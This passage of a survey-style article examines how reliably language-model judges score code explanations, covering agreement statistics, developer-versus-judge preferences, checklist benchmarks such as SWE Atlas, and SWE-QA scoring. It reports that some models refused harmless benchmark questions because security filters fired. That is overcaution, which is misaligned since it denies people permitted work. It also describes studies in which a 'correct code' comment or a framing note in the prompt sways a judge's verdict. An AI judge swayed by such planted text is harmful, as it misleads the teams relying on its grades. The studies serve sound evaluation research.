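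Now a judge gives the first two items a 4. On the first it is 1 point from every rater, so *D* is 1. On the second it matches two raters and is 1 point from the third, so *D* is 1/3. In both cases *R* − *D* is 1, so the top of the fraction is just the sum of the weights, 2 + 2/3 = 8/3. On the bottom, the first item adds 2 × 2 and the second 2/3 × 2/3, which makes 40/9. The result is

$$\text{HCA}=\frac{8}{3}\div\frac{40}{9}=0.60$$

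The judge has covered 60% of the distance between random scoring and human agreement.

On the second item, the judge was closer to the raters (1/3) than they were to each other (2/3) because it gave the middle score. If it had also given the first item a 5, its HCA would have been 1.05. A score above 1 therefore means that the judge stays nearer to the middle of the panel than a typical rater does, not that it judges quality better.

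For the content adequacy of Java summaries, GPT-4-turbo had an HCA of 0.57 and Opus 4.8 had 0.59. For Python summaries, they had 0.66 and 0.57. QwQ-32B, a fairly small open model from the original study, had the highest HCA across summaries and commit messages, 0.91 for "why". HCA exceeded 1 only for readability, where CodeVisionary had 1.13, SE-Jury 1.09 and the older Claude 3 Sonnet 1.01. People agreed so little on readability that a random scorer was almost as close to a rater as another rater was. When agreement is that low, small differences between judges change HCA a lot, and He and colleagues warn against ranking judges on that data.

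HCA and alpha can also lead to different conclusions about whether a judge matches people. On the conciseness of Java summaries, CodeVisionary's alpha was 0.53, close to the 0.56 for people, but its HCA was 0.05, hardly better than random. GPT-4-turbo had a lower alpha (0.45) but a higher HCA (0.29). The likely reason is again the large number of 5s. A random scorer that gives each score as often as the raters do will mostly give 5s, so when a judge gives a 4 to a summary that everyone scored 5, it is usually further from their score than the random scorer.

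### Small panels and borrowed prompts

Three raters are few for this analysis. Some of the unanimous scores must be due to chance, and a fourth rater would have disagreed with some of them. The groups where all three raters differed contain only 18 to 68 summaries, depending on the criterion and language. He and colleagues also tried averaging a separate alpha for each rater instead of computing one for all raters together. On the code summaries, this changed the matched gap by up to 0.11, which is too little to close the 0.26 gap on Java content adequacy but could matter for the smaller gaps.

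The newer models were also at a disadvantage, because He and colleagues gave them, word for word, the plain prompt that had worked best with GPT-4-turbo on these same summaries, including its backwards definition of conciseness. The results are reasonable evidence of what a team gets when it switches to a newer model and keeps its old prompt. They are weaker evidence of how well the newer models could judge with instructions suited to them.

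A model's HCA can depend heavily on the judging method. On the conciseness of Python summaries, GPT-5.4-mini had an HCA of 0.12 when it judged alone, 0.49 inside CodeVisionary and −0.69 inside SE-Jury. The gap between the two multi-agent methods is far larger than any gap between the newer single models on that criterion.

Each judge also scored each summary only once. A language model may give a different score if asked again, and the confidence intervals don't reflect this because He and colleagues resampled summaries, not replies. For commit messages, they averaged three runs of each newer single model and found no consistent improvement there either, so chance variation between replies is unlikely to explain the whole result.

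### When the raters agree and are wrong

All of these measures treat the raters' consensus as the standard. Suppose three raters skim `find_min` and each give the explanation "Returns the smallest value in a list" a 5 for content adequacy. The function actually returns a position, so a judge that grades the explanation correctly would give it a 1. If this were the first item in the HCA example, the judge's score would fall from 0.60 to −0.75, which is worse than random, even though its grade was right. The item would count heavily because the raters were unanimous.

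How often this happens with code summaries is unknown, but *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to check people's labels in existing datasets and found that 6% to 21% were wrong. When a model was more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, it was right over two thirds of the time. Some of GPT-4-turbo's shortfall on the unanimous summaries could therefore come from the raters' mistakes, but it could equally come from the model's, and alpha can't be used to separate the two.

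Raters can also agree with one another while measuring something other than what the researcher intended. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, depending on the criterion, and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, each correlating at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. But their scores depended on the article and hardly at all on which program had written the summary, so they were useless for comparing programs. A matched baseline computed from the crowdworkers alone would have made the model look like a complete failure, but the experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the model did.

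The choice of raters therefore matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. The expertise of Crupi and colleagues' raters is a reason to take their consensus seriously, but a misleading function name could still fool them.

Where the right answers are known, agreement with people can be a good guide to accuracy. Omar and colleagues included a dataset of small photographs with known labels, on which people were right 94% of the time. Of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, 8 passed their test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But recognising what is in a photograph is easier than checking a summary of a long function. The test also can't detect a mistake that the people and the model share, such as assuming from the name `find_min` that the function finds a minimum.

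## What models reward in an explanation and developers do not

Crupi and colleagues' raters followed a rubric written by researchers, but a developer who asks a coding assistant for help has no rubric and takes whichever answer seems more useful. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal and colleagues, 2026) compared such choices with the verdicts of 13 judge models, using a method called TRACE (Tool for Rubric Analysis in Code Evaluation). Even the best judges matched developers' preferences only 6–18% above chance. Judges and developers weighted 8 criteria significantly differently. One was the length of code explanations in chat, where judges preferred longer explanations and developers preferred shorter ones.

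### How TRACE estimates what each side rewards

TRACE uses 500 pairs of answers from each of three settings, and in every pair a developer had already picked a winner. In code completion, an editor extension offered two ways to continue the code. In code editing, two models carried out the same requested change. The chat pairs come from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two models and choose the better reply. The analysis has three steps:

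1. GPT-4o reads a sample of pairs, along with comments in which engineers explained their own choices, and lists ways in which the answers differ. It then merges overlapping items into about ten criteria per setting, each with a high end and a low end.
2. GPT-5.1 decides which answer in each pair is higher on each criterion. It does this twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and the pair counts as a tie if the decision changes.
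3. A logistic regression estimates how strongly each criterion predicts the developers' choices. A separate regression does the same for each judge.

In outline, the regression is

$$P(\text{first answer chosen})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i\beta_i s_i}}$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the first answer is higher on criterion *i*, −1 if the second is, and 0 for a tie. The weight $\beta_i$ is large when the criterion matters a lot. TRACE subtracts the developers' weight from the judge's, so a positive difference means that the judge rewards the quality more than developers do. If developers would split evenly between two answers, a judge with a difference of 0.355 on one criterion, and none on the others, would choose the answer that is higher on it 59% of the time.

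Language models both propose the criteria and apply them, so any tendency that GPT-5.1 shares with the judges affects every weight. The criteria also overlap. A detailed explanation is usually a more complete answer, and 500 pairs is a small sample for separating the two.

### Why the headline figures changed

An earlier abstract reported 35 significant sources of misalignment and said the best judges were 12–23% worse than human annotators. The new figures look very different, but most of the change seems to come from what the researchers counted.

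Each of the 35 was a combination of one judge and one criterion, so if four judges overvalued explanation, that counted as four. The 8 are criteria, apparently with the judges pooled. The smaller number is easier to defend because 13 judges and about thirty criteria make nearly 400 combinations, and about 20 of those would look significant at the 95% level by chance alone.

The majority vote of three engineers matched the original developer's choice on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chat answers, while the best LLM judge in each setting reached 61%, 51% and 58%. But the engineers saw only 30 pairs per setting, so the margin of error on the engineers' chat figure is about 16 points, more than the 12-point gap between them and the best judge. The engineers also voted as a group and saw each pair once, while each judge worked alone and had to give the same correct verdict with the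 pair shown in both orders.

The later abstract compares the judges with chance instead, and its range is consistent with their accuracy on only the pairs where swapping the answers left the verdict unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4 was right on 68% of such completion pairs, 18 points above chance. Excluding the other pairs gives a fairer measure of a judge's preferences but hides how often its verdict depends on the order of the answers. Llama 3.1 70B was right on 67% of the chat pairs where its verdict stayed the same, but those pairs made up only 42% of the total.

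### The finding on explanations

The criterion behind the chat result is called "code explanation and clarity". Its high end is a clear, detailed explanation of the code, and its low end is one that lacks clarity and detail. The earlier version of the study lists four judges that gave it significantly more weight than developers did:

| Judge | Judge's weight minus developers' weight |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.355 |
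| o3-mini | +0.328 |
| GPT-4o | +0.303 |
| Skywork Critic 70B | +0.280 |

The prompt had told all the judges not to let length influence them. No judge differed significantly in the other direction, and that is more persuasive than the size of any one of these numbers. On "completeness and precision", by contrast, the judges were split. Prometheus 2, a small model trained for judging, gave it much more weight than developers did (+0.939), while GPT-4o gave it less (−0.394).

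Instead, developers seem to have wanted an answer fitted to their problem. Three judges undervalued domain-specific detail by 0.6 to 0.75, about twice the differences on explanation.

This isn't quite evidence of a preference for length, because GPT-5.1 compared clarity and detail and didn't count words. A positive difference could also mean that developers like explanation, but less than the judges do. The researchers kept only chat pairs where the question was about writing or fixing code and both replies contained code, which excluded requests that mainly ask for an explanation. Developers who ask how a function works may want more explanation than those who just want a working one.

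Telling the judges what developers value didn't reliably help. When the prompt included the whole list of criteria, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on completions with a stable verdict rose from 62% to 64%. Prometheus 2 improved from 54% to 62%, but the share of pairs on which it gave no usable or stable verdict rose from 45% to 58%. *From Metrics to Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in ten models rating code readability. Guidance from developers made the models consider many more of the aspects that matter to people, but their scores also varied more. Those scores correlated with people's at 0.25 for Java and at practically zero for Python and for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors.

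### Changing the surface and keeping the code

The answers in TRACE differ in many ways at once. Testing whether a particular feature sways a judge requires changing only that feature. Two studies do this, though both test judgments of code rather than explanations.

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, took 2,000 solutions to beginners' contest problems in five programming languages, half of them correct and half wrong. They removed all comments, then made one of six changes, none of which affects what the code does. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 judged whether each solution was correct. These are the results for two of them on Python:

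| Change to the code | GPT-4o: correct accepted | GPT-4o: wrong accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 37% | 64% | 19% |
| A comment saying "correct code" | 92% | 49% | 83% | 35% |
| A comment implying an expert author | 85% | 39% | 63% | 19% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87% | 45% | 73% | 31% |
| A comment implying a beginner | 80% | 29% | 53% | 13% |
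| Comments describing a different task | 61% | 18% | 49% | 15% |
| One unused function | 78% | 33% | 61% | 20% |

The two-word comment made both judges more likely to accept both correct and incorrect code. GPT-4o's largest drop came from the misleading comments, which cut its acceptance of correct Java solutions from 87% to 60%. The question was whether the code worked, so a false comment should not have changed the answer. A judge that relies on a comment over the code may also rely on a function name like `find_min` when it grades an explanation.

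Only heavy padding had a clear effect. Adding one unused function did not shift the judges in a consistent direction. When Moon and colleagues added eight to Python code, making it more than five times as long without changing what it did, Gemini 2.0 Flash's false acceptance rate rose from 37% to 53%.

Asking Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the average shift on wrong code from 8.4 to 4.1 points, but it also lowered accuracy on the unchanged code from 72% to 67%.

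Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, left the code alone and changed what the prompt said about it. They used 5,352 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, covering code generation, code repair and the writing of tests. The three judges were Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and a GPT model. Besides swapping the order, the researchers added notes to the prompt that always described the first answer in one way and the second in another. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on code generation show how far a note can override the code:

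| How the note described the first answer | Chose it when it was right | Chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No note | 61% | 56% |
| Confident and constructive in tone | 93% | 92% |
| A refined revision | 87% | 83% |
| In line with an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| Extended and highly detailed | 30% | 28% |

This judge could barely distinguish right code from wrong even without a note, so it had little ability to resist a note's influence. The GPT model was much more accurate, and the notes affected it less. When the right answer came first, describing it as extended and detailed lowered the model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on code generation and from 77% to 62% on tests. Several other notes raised its accuracy, but Zhao and colleagues tested it only with the right answer first, and in that setup a judge that simply favours the described answer also appears more accurate. A note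 attributing the answer to the judge's own model family made almost no difference on code generation. Similarly, Crupi and colleagues found no self-preference in GPT-4-turbo.

The answer labeled "extended and highly detailed" lost, but its text was no longer than before. The label may have prompted the judges to penalize verbosity, since the note called the other answer "concise, to-the-point". The result doesn't necessarily contradict TRACE, because in TRACE and in the test with unused functions, the answers did contain extra material, and it helped. If the label did have this effect, asking a model whether padding is a fault is a poor way to find out whether padding will raise the scores it gives. No one has yet tested this on explanations by varying the label and the length separately.

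### How length distorts a comparison of two explainers

Suppose a team is choosing between two assistants that explain code. The first writes like the purpose statement for `find_min`: "Returns the index of the smallest element in a list." The second writes like the padded explanation, which says the same thing in four times as many words. Developers would probably prefer the first. Even if they had no preference, a judge that gave explanation the same extra weight as GPT-5 does and mistook padding for detail would choose the second for about 59 of every 100 functions.

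A larger test doesn't help. With 1,000 functions, the second assistant would still win 59% of the time, but the margin of error would shrink to 3 points, so the team would be more confident in a result that comes entirely from the judge.

The bias can also hide real errors. Suppose the short explanations are all correct, while the padded assistant explains 10 functions in 100 incorrectly. Suppose also that this judge notices a quarter of the wrong explanations, a higher rate than most of the judges in Jain and colleagues' study, and otherwise follows its preference for length. The padded assistant still wins about 57 to 43.

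Order effects are easier to remove than length effects. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the first answer 58% of the time without any note, which would favour whichever assistant the team always showed first. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels that advantage, but not the effect of length, because a padded explanation is just as long in either position.

A judge that favors longer explanations can still pass an accuracy test if the correct explanations in the test pairs are usually longer than the wrong ones. Between the padded explanation and the incorrect "Returns the smallest value in a list", it chooses the padded one, which is correct, but perhaps only because it is longer. The judge will look reliable until it is given a short correct explanation and a long false one.

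### Preference and correctness

A defender of the judges could reply that developers aren't always right about explanations. For an empty list, `find_min` returns position 0, which doesn't exist, so looking it up causes an error. An explanation that mentions this is longer but tells the reader something true and useful. A developer in a hurry might still prefer the shorter explanation, and a judge that chose the longer one would then be right about content adequacy.

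The reply has some force against TRACE, which uses one developer's choice as its standard. On edits, the majority of three engineers disagreed with that choice in a third of cases. Balse and colleagues' experiment with teaching assistants suggests that people can also prefer an explanation without noticing that it is false.

It doesn't justify the shifts in the two controlled studies, where tests or known outputs had established which code was right. The code stayed the same while the verdict changed, so at least one of the two verdicts had to be wrong. It also doesn't justify padding, which adds words but no facts. To tell useful detail from padding, a team has to check what the extra sentences say and whether they are true of the code. Neither a developer's vote nor a judge's verdict on the whole answer records that.

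## Checklists for explanations of whole codebases

A checklist rubric grades an explanation with yes-or-no statements, each about one thing that particular explanation should contain. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Scale AI, uses checklists to grade what AI models write about large programs. Its question-answering part has 124 questions about 11 real software projects. Software engineers wrote the questions and an average of 10.5 checklist items for each. An answer passes only if it meets every item.

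The models work as agents, so they can search a copy of the project, run the program and watch what happens before they answer. Many questions are about behaviour that is hard to work out by reading the code.

### One question and five of its items

One question concerns k6, a program that tests websites by sending them many requests and timing the replies. A developer has seen strange timings and wants to know whether k6 measures them wrongly. The leaderboard page for Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* gives five of the items, paraphrased here next to what the developer saw:

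| What the developer saw | What the answer must explain |
|---|---|
| Every request after the first spends no time on connecting. | k6 reuses the connection that is already open. |
| The "blocked" time is sometimes near zero and sometimes half a second. | Requests sometimes wait for a free connection. |
| On one Windows machine, all the timings are occasionally zero. | The system clock is too coarse to tell the timestamps apart, so this isn't a bug in the measuring code. |
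| The functions that record a connection attempt run several times for one request. | The program tries the two versions of the internet protocol, IPv4 and IPv6, at the same time. |
| k6 marks a connection as new, but its timestamps show no time spent on connecting. | This is a documented quirk of the standard library of Go, the language k6 is written in. |

Each item states one fact, so a judge can look for it in the answer without knowing much about k6. An answer that explains four of the symptoms but gets the Windows one wrong fails, as does an answer that explains none.

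### How the engineers write and filter the items

The engineers first get to know a project, then write the question, the items and a reference answer that passes all of them. Each item should cover a single point, leave little room for interpretation and make sense without outside knowledge. A separate team reviews the task, and then three experts examine the items independently. Scale deletes any item that at least two of the experts call invalid, ambiguous or over-prescriptive. It also drops questions whose remaining items cover too little of the answer.

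Some doubtful items still get through. Raghavendra and colleagues print all 11 items for a question about how Grafana, a monitoring program, handles alerts when overloaded. The question doesn't mention retries, but the last item requires a description of how Grafana retries failed evaluations, so someone could answer everything the question asks and still fail.

Another Grafana item only requires the answer to report whether results appear out of order. The item's examples suggest that they don't, but a judge that applies the item literally would also pass an answer claiming that they do. The k6 items are safer because they include the correct explanation.

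#### Negative items

Scale AI's dataset page, *SWE-Atlas QnA*, describes positive items, which are claims the answer must contain, and negative items, which are claims it must not contain. The judge decides only whether the claim is present. If a negative item's claim is present, the answer fails.

A checklist for `find_min` could have three items, probably more than such a short function needs:

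- Positive: the function returns a position in the list.
- Positive: the element at that position is the smallest.
- Negative: the function returns the smallest value itself.

Suppose an answer reads, "Returns the index of the smallest element, so `find_min(prices)` gives you the lowest price." It passes both positive items because its first half is correct. Only the negative item detects that the second half is false.

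Negative items are easy to word badly. The published judge prompt for SWE Atlas's code-restructuring tasks gives an example item that begins "Does NOT introduce", then tells the judge to reply YES if the model *did* introduce the thing in question. A judge that read the item literally would give the opposite reply. Crupi and colleagues' prompt had a similar problem with its backwards definition of conciseness. The negative items in the SWE Atlas paper's sample restructuring task avoid this by naming the fault directly, for example "Modifies existing test files in the repository".

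### What the evidence on the judge supports

The judge is Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, and it considers each item separately. Raghavendra and colleagues tested it and several other models:

| Comparison | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with one another | 1,306 item verdicts | Kappa of 0.74 to 0.84 |
| Opus 4.5 with itself over five runs | 510 items from 30 answers | Same verdict every time on 99.2% of items |
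| Opus 4.5 with people | 200 item verdicts | Kappa of 0.88 |
| GPT-5 with people | The same 200 | Kappa of 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with people | The same 200 | Kappa of 0.78 |

The first two rows contain no human verdicts, so they can't show that the judge is right. A judge that marks an item as met whenever the answer contains the right function name would give the same verdict on every run, even when that verdict is wrong. Three models that all took this shortcut would also agree with one another.

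Disagreement between models is more informative, because when two judges disagree on a clear yes-or-no item, one of them must be wrong. The paper doesn't report what share of the items the answers met. If the share was between half and three quarters, a kappa of 0.74 means that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 disagreed on roughly 10–13% of the items, so their error rates must average at least 5%.

The best evidence for the judge is its agreement with human graders. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.88 means that Opus 4.5 and the human graders disagreed on only 9 to 12 of the 200 verdicts. This is much closer agreement than GPT-4-turbo reached on code summaries. One likely reason is that a narrow factual item leaves less to interpret than a five-point scale.

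But the 200 verdicts cover explanations, tests and restructured code together, and there is no separate figure for explanations. Checking whether a function has moved to another file may well be easier than checking whether a paragraph explains the cause of a bug. The graded work came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so Opus 4.5, as the judge, graded some of its own work. Raghavendra and colleagues also chose it as the judge because it did best on these same verdicts, which biases its figure slightly upward. There is also no matched human baseline, because no figure is given for how well people agree with one another on the items.

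### When every item must pass

Small errors on single items add up to large errors on whole answers. Suppose an answer really does meet all *n* items, and the judge wrongly rejects each one with probability *e*, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{correct answer fails})=1-(1-e)^n$$

| Judge's error rate per item | 5 items | 10.5 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
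| 2% | 10% | 19% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 42% | 64% |

With the average SWE Atlas checklist, a judge that is right 99% of the time on each item fails 10% of correct answers, and one that is right 95% of the time fails 42%. Scale Labs gives a higher average of 12.3 items per question, which would raise the 42% to 47%. Questions with long checklists are also harder to pass, even if the answers are just as good.

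If an answer must satisfy every checklist item to pass, one that misses a single item passes only when the judge errs on that item and on no other. At a 5% error rate, this happens about 3% of the time. Requiring every item therefore keeps the false acceptance rate low for any mistake the checklist covers, but it also causes many false rejections.

The 5% row is close to the judge's rate of disagreement with people, but it is probably too pessimistic. Some of those disagreements must be human mistakes, and in others the judge may have been too lenient. If the judge independently rejected 5% of the checklist items that answers met, even a perfect model would pass only about 58% of the questions, but the best model on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5, passes 63%, with a margin of error of 5 points. So either the judge makes this kind of error less often, or its errors cluster in the same answers.

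The judge's errors are quite likely to cluster by question. A badly worded checklist item could make the judge reject good answers to one question from every model without affecting the other questions. Running the judge again wouldn't help much, because it nearly always gives the same verdict.

A low pass rate doesn't always mean poor explanations, even with a perfect judge. One question is why SimpleLogin, an email service, sometimes sends replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 found the cause, set up a test database and showed a reply reaching the wrong person. Its answer failed because it hadn't also tested a reply that matched no contact. Scale also fails any answer if the agent has left changes in the project's code, and counts refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused unusually often because harmless questions set off their security filters.

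### Scoring five general qualities instead

*SWE-QA* (Peng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rubric for every question. It has 720 questions about 15 Python projects, and experts have checked the reference answer to each question. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares an answer with the reference and gives it up to 20 points each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. Its instructions are to grade strictly and to choose the lower score when in doubt.

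On this scale, a strength in one quality can make up for a weakness in another. GPT-5.1 scored 61 out of 100 on average without seeing the project. It got 33 of the 40 points for relevance and clarity, since a model can stay on topic and write clearly while guessing, but only 17 of the 40 for correctness and completeness. On a checklist where every item must pass, clear writing can't make up for a missing fact.

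Three software engineers also scored GPT-5.1's answers on the same five qualities, without knowing which method produced each answer. The table shows average totals out of 100 and average clarity out of 20.

| How GPT-5.1 got its information | Total, judge | Total, engineers | Clarity, judge | Clarity, engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the project | 61.4 | 66.4 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| Search for relevant functions | 66.6 | 73.5 | 16.2 | 18.3 |
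| Search for relevant blocks of lines | 66.8 | 73.6 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| SWE-agent, which explores the files | 69.2 | 81.8 | 16.3 | 18.5 |
| OpenHands, another such agent | 70.8 | 82.3 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

The judge and the engineers ranked the five methods in the same order by total score. There are 120 possible orders, so this is unlikely to be luck. But the judge gave its highest clarity score to the answers that the engineers found least clear, although the engineers' average clarity scores were all very close.

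Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the judge agrees closely with people is fair for the order of the methods. But the judge's totals were 5 to 13 points lower than the engineers', with the largest gaps for the best methods. The published comparison contains only averages, so it doesn't show how often the judge and the engineers gave similar scores to the same answer.

### Ranking systems and grading single answers

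Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, do report agreement on single answers. They used the SWE-QA questions and scoring to compare two ways for a model to find the code it needs: looking up relevant passages in an index (semantic search) and sending a second agent to explore the files and report back (deep agentic search). Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers. A score of 70 or more was a pass, 50 to 70 a partial pass, and anything lower a fail.

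Three engineers graded 800 of the answers. The judge's verdict matched the engineers' majority verdict on 84% of them (kappa 0.74) and differed on the other 128. Its scores differed from the engineers' mean score by an average of 5.2 points. The engineers agreed more with each other (kappa 0.81), even though agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with individuals.

The judge's comparison of the two search methods seems fairly reliable. Semantic search scored 7 to 31 points higher with each of the four models the researchers tried. Moving the pass mark anywhere between 50 and 90 changed the size of its lead but never reversed it.

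The judge can do both because averaging reduces random errors. Each combination of model and search method answered 720 questions. If the judge's errors average 5.2 points and are equally likely to be too high or too low, the error in a combination's average score would typically be about a quarter of a point. A single answer's score keeps its full error. For example, if the engineers give an answer 72 and the judge gives it 67, it drops from a pass to a partial pass.

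Errors that are the same for every system also cancel out when ranking systems, much as GPT-3.5-turbo scored code summaries too high but still ranked their sources correctly. In *Code-QA-Bench*, another test of answers about whole projects, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) say that a judge's consistency matters more for ranking models than the absolute accuracy of its scores.

That is true only if the judge is equally strict with every system. In Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues' study, the judge's scores differed from the engineers' by an average of 4.1 points for semantic search and 6.8 for deep agentic search, whose answers were longer and more complex. The agreement figures don't show whether the judge was too harsh or too generous to those answers. If it was consistently too harsh, adding more questions wouldn't fix the comparison. An error of that size could explain most of the smallest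 lead, which was 6.7 points.

Peng, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the highest agreement figure in *DEEPREPOQA*, which introduces a new agent for answering questions about code. On 360 answers from six systems, the average score from three judge models had a correlation of 0.972 with the average score from three experts. When they turned the scores into choices between two systems, the models' choices matched the experts' 88.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.725.

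A wide range of answer quality raises a correlation, as it did for CodeRPE, and choosing between two similar answers is harder. The two sets of scores also differed by 5.22 points on average. The paper compares this with a typical gap of about 25 points between systems, but in its main results with the same model, GPT-5.1, the best and worst of the six systems are only 18 points apart, and SWE-agent and OpenHands are about 1 point apart.

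Averaging over judges and experts helps too. Correlations between one judge and one expert ranged from 0.66 to 0.92, so a team with a single judge can expect a correlation in that range. Clarity was again the weak point, with an alpha among experts of 0.32, compared with at least 0.82 for each of the other four qualities. Zhang and colleagues left clarity out of their rubric because they cared more about whether the model had found the right code and described it accurately.

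### What a checklist misses

Positive items can't catch a false statement that they don't mention. An answer to the k6 question could explain all five symptoms correctly and then recommend a setting that doesn't exist. It would pass all five published items, and only a negative item about that setting could make it fail. Engineers can write negative items only for mistakes they expect, such as confusing a position with a value, and a model can make others. Even if the judge detects such a mistake, it has nowhere to record it, because its only task is to decide whether each listed claim is present.

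Extra text also rarely lowers the score. Adding a paragraph can satisfy another positive item but can't undo one the answer already meets, so the checklist rewards a model for mentioning everything it found. Scale Labs reports that the top models usually write more than 1,200 words and that models with longer answers pass more questions. Some of that extra length is surely real thoroughness. But a developer might prefer 300 words that explain the cause, and the checklist gives no credit for leaving things out.

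The opposite problem is a correct answer that the author didn't foresee. DeepRepoQA includes a question about redesigning a collapsible panel so that its visual theme can change while the program runs. The reference answer passes the theme through CSS variables, a feature of web style sheets. The agent proposed a different design that the researchers considered technically sound, but the judge gave it 7 out of 20 for correctness. Peng and colleagues blame this partly on the scoring method, which compares every answer with a single reference.

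That judge used a scale, but a checklist written from the same reference would probably be harsher. If one item required CSS variables, the agent's design would fail outright. SWE Atlas has its experts look for such over-prescriptive items, but they can recognise one only if they think of another good solution themselves. Three reviewers are unlikely to think of every good answer to a design question, whereas a question about what existing code does usually has one set of facts to find.

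## How a rubric should change with the complexity of the code

The average SWE Atlas question has more than ten checklist items, which is far too many for a single line such as `best = i`. The table orders the cases discussed so far by how much code the explanation covers.

| Code | What a good explanation contains | Likely errors | Who can score it | Rubric that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One statement | What the line does, or why it is there if the question asks that | Reading the line aloud without understanding it | Anyone who knows the language | Right or wrong, with a definition of "right" |
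| Short function | The purpose, in terms of what goes in and what comes out | A purpose guessed from the name, or steps with no purpose | A programmer or a trained teaching assistant | A few required facts, or one scale such as the seven-point one |
| Long function | The purpose, the main steps and the conditions that change the result | Missing branches, padding, or the textbook algorithm instead of this one | An experienced programmer with time to run the code | Separate scores for content and conciseness, plus facts that must be right |
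| Codebase | The answer to one question, with facts from several files | A plausible cause that isn't the real one | Someone who knows the project | A checklist for that question, including negative items |

Line count alone doesn't settle which row applies, because people use "complexity" for three different things.

### Size, outside knowledge and depth

Larger code with more branches and loops has more facts that an explanation can get wrong. A rubric for a function with twelve branches therefore needs a longer list of facts to check than a rubric for `find_min`, which has one loop and one condition.

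Very short code can still require a lot of outside knowledge to explain. *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments* (Guelman, Leal and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-line Java method, `setFixedInput`, that only stores a true-or-false setting. Given only those lines, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that the method sets whether the input is fixed. According to the developer's comment, the setting controls whether the program returns −1 for unknown text keys or runs faster and gives an undefined result for them. The model's comment got the lowest score. A judge that saw only the three lines could not have known what was missing, so here the rubric has to supply the facts or the scorer has to know the project.

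Even for one line of code, a rubric should state whether an answer must explain what the line does or why it is there. "Sets `best` to 0" fully explains what `best = 0` does, but not why the line is there, which is that the first element is the smallest one seen before the loop starts. A mismatch over which explanation was required accounts for many of the correct explanations that GPT-3.5 rejected in the Pittsburgh study.

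### Whether complex code gets worse explanations

The evidence on this is thin, and it points in two directions.

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, had GPT-4 explain a program, changed one detail of the code, and had GPT-4 explain it again in a new session. Then they checked whether a person could identify the change from the two explanations. In one program, the method `get_min` returned the first element of a heap, which keeps its smallest element first. After they changed the method to return the last element, GPT-4 still wrote that it returns the smallest.

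Across 324 such changes to 12 Python programs, the explanations revealed 76.5% of the changes in single functions, 33.3% in programs with one class, 28.4% in programs with several classes, and 17.3% in programs that also run several threads.

That is a steep drop, but each figure comes from only three programs. An explanation also failed the test if it left out the changed detail, even when everything in it was true. Explanations of longer programs have to leave out more, so some of the drop probably reflects their level of detail rather than their accuracy. Newer models also do better. On 150 changes to 50 human-written programs, mostly single functions, GPT-5.2's explanations revealed 85.3% of the changes and GPT-4's revealed 49.3%. Khatib and colleagues didn't run GPT-5.2 on the complex programs, so nobody knows how much of the drop remains with that model.

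Guelman and colleagues found a weak relation in the opposite direction. Two of them scored 415 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments against the developers' own, and the scores correlated at 0.27 with the number of lines and 0.28 with a measure of complexity. They suggest that longer code gives the model more context. The correlations could also come from mixing two kinds of comment, since classes are usually longer than methods and 72% of the comments on whole classes got the top score, compared with 52% of those on single methods. Either way, a comment can be as good as the developer's and still omit the one detail that Khatib and colleagues would have changed.

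*Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) informally reports that, on questions requiring outside knowledge, models did well when asked about using a well-documented library but badly when asked about configuration or connecting one piece of software to another.

The depth of a question seems to affect scores only slightly. *RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 500 questions that developers had asked about real projects. The average score was 54% on the structure of a project, 52% on its behaviour and 51% on implementation details. In Peng and colleagues' *SWE-QA*, the OpenHands agent had more trouble with "what" and "where" questions than with the other types. Perhaps a "why" question leaves more room for a reasonable general answer than a "where" question, which has one right answer that the agent must find.

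No study seems to have examined how an LLM judge's accuracy on explanations changes as the code gets more complex. Comparing the existing studies of judges can't show this either, because they differ in too many other ways.

### General and question-specific rubrics

A general rubric applies the same criteria to every question, while a question-specific one lists what this particular answer needs. The clearest comparison of the two comes from grading students' code, not explanations. Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025), in *Rubric Is All You Need*, had a group of language models vote on marks under each kind of rubric. They then sorted the marks into five bands and computed Cohen's kappa with human marks:

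| What the models graded | General rubric | Question-specific rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 80 answers to a Java exam | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 150 solutions to 25 algorithm problems | 0.16 | 0.65 |

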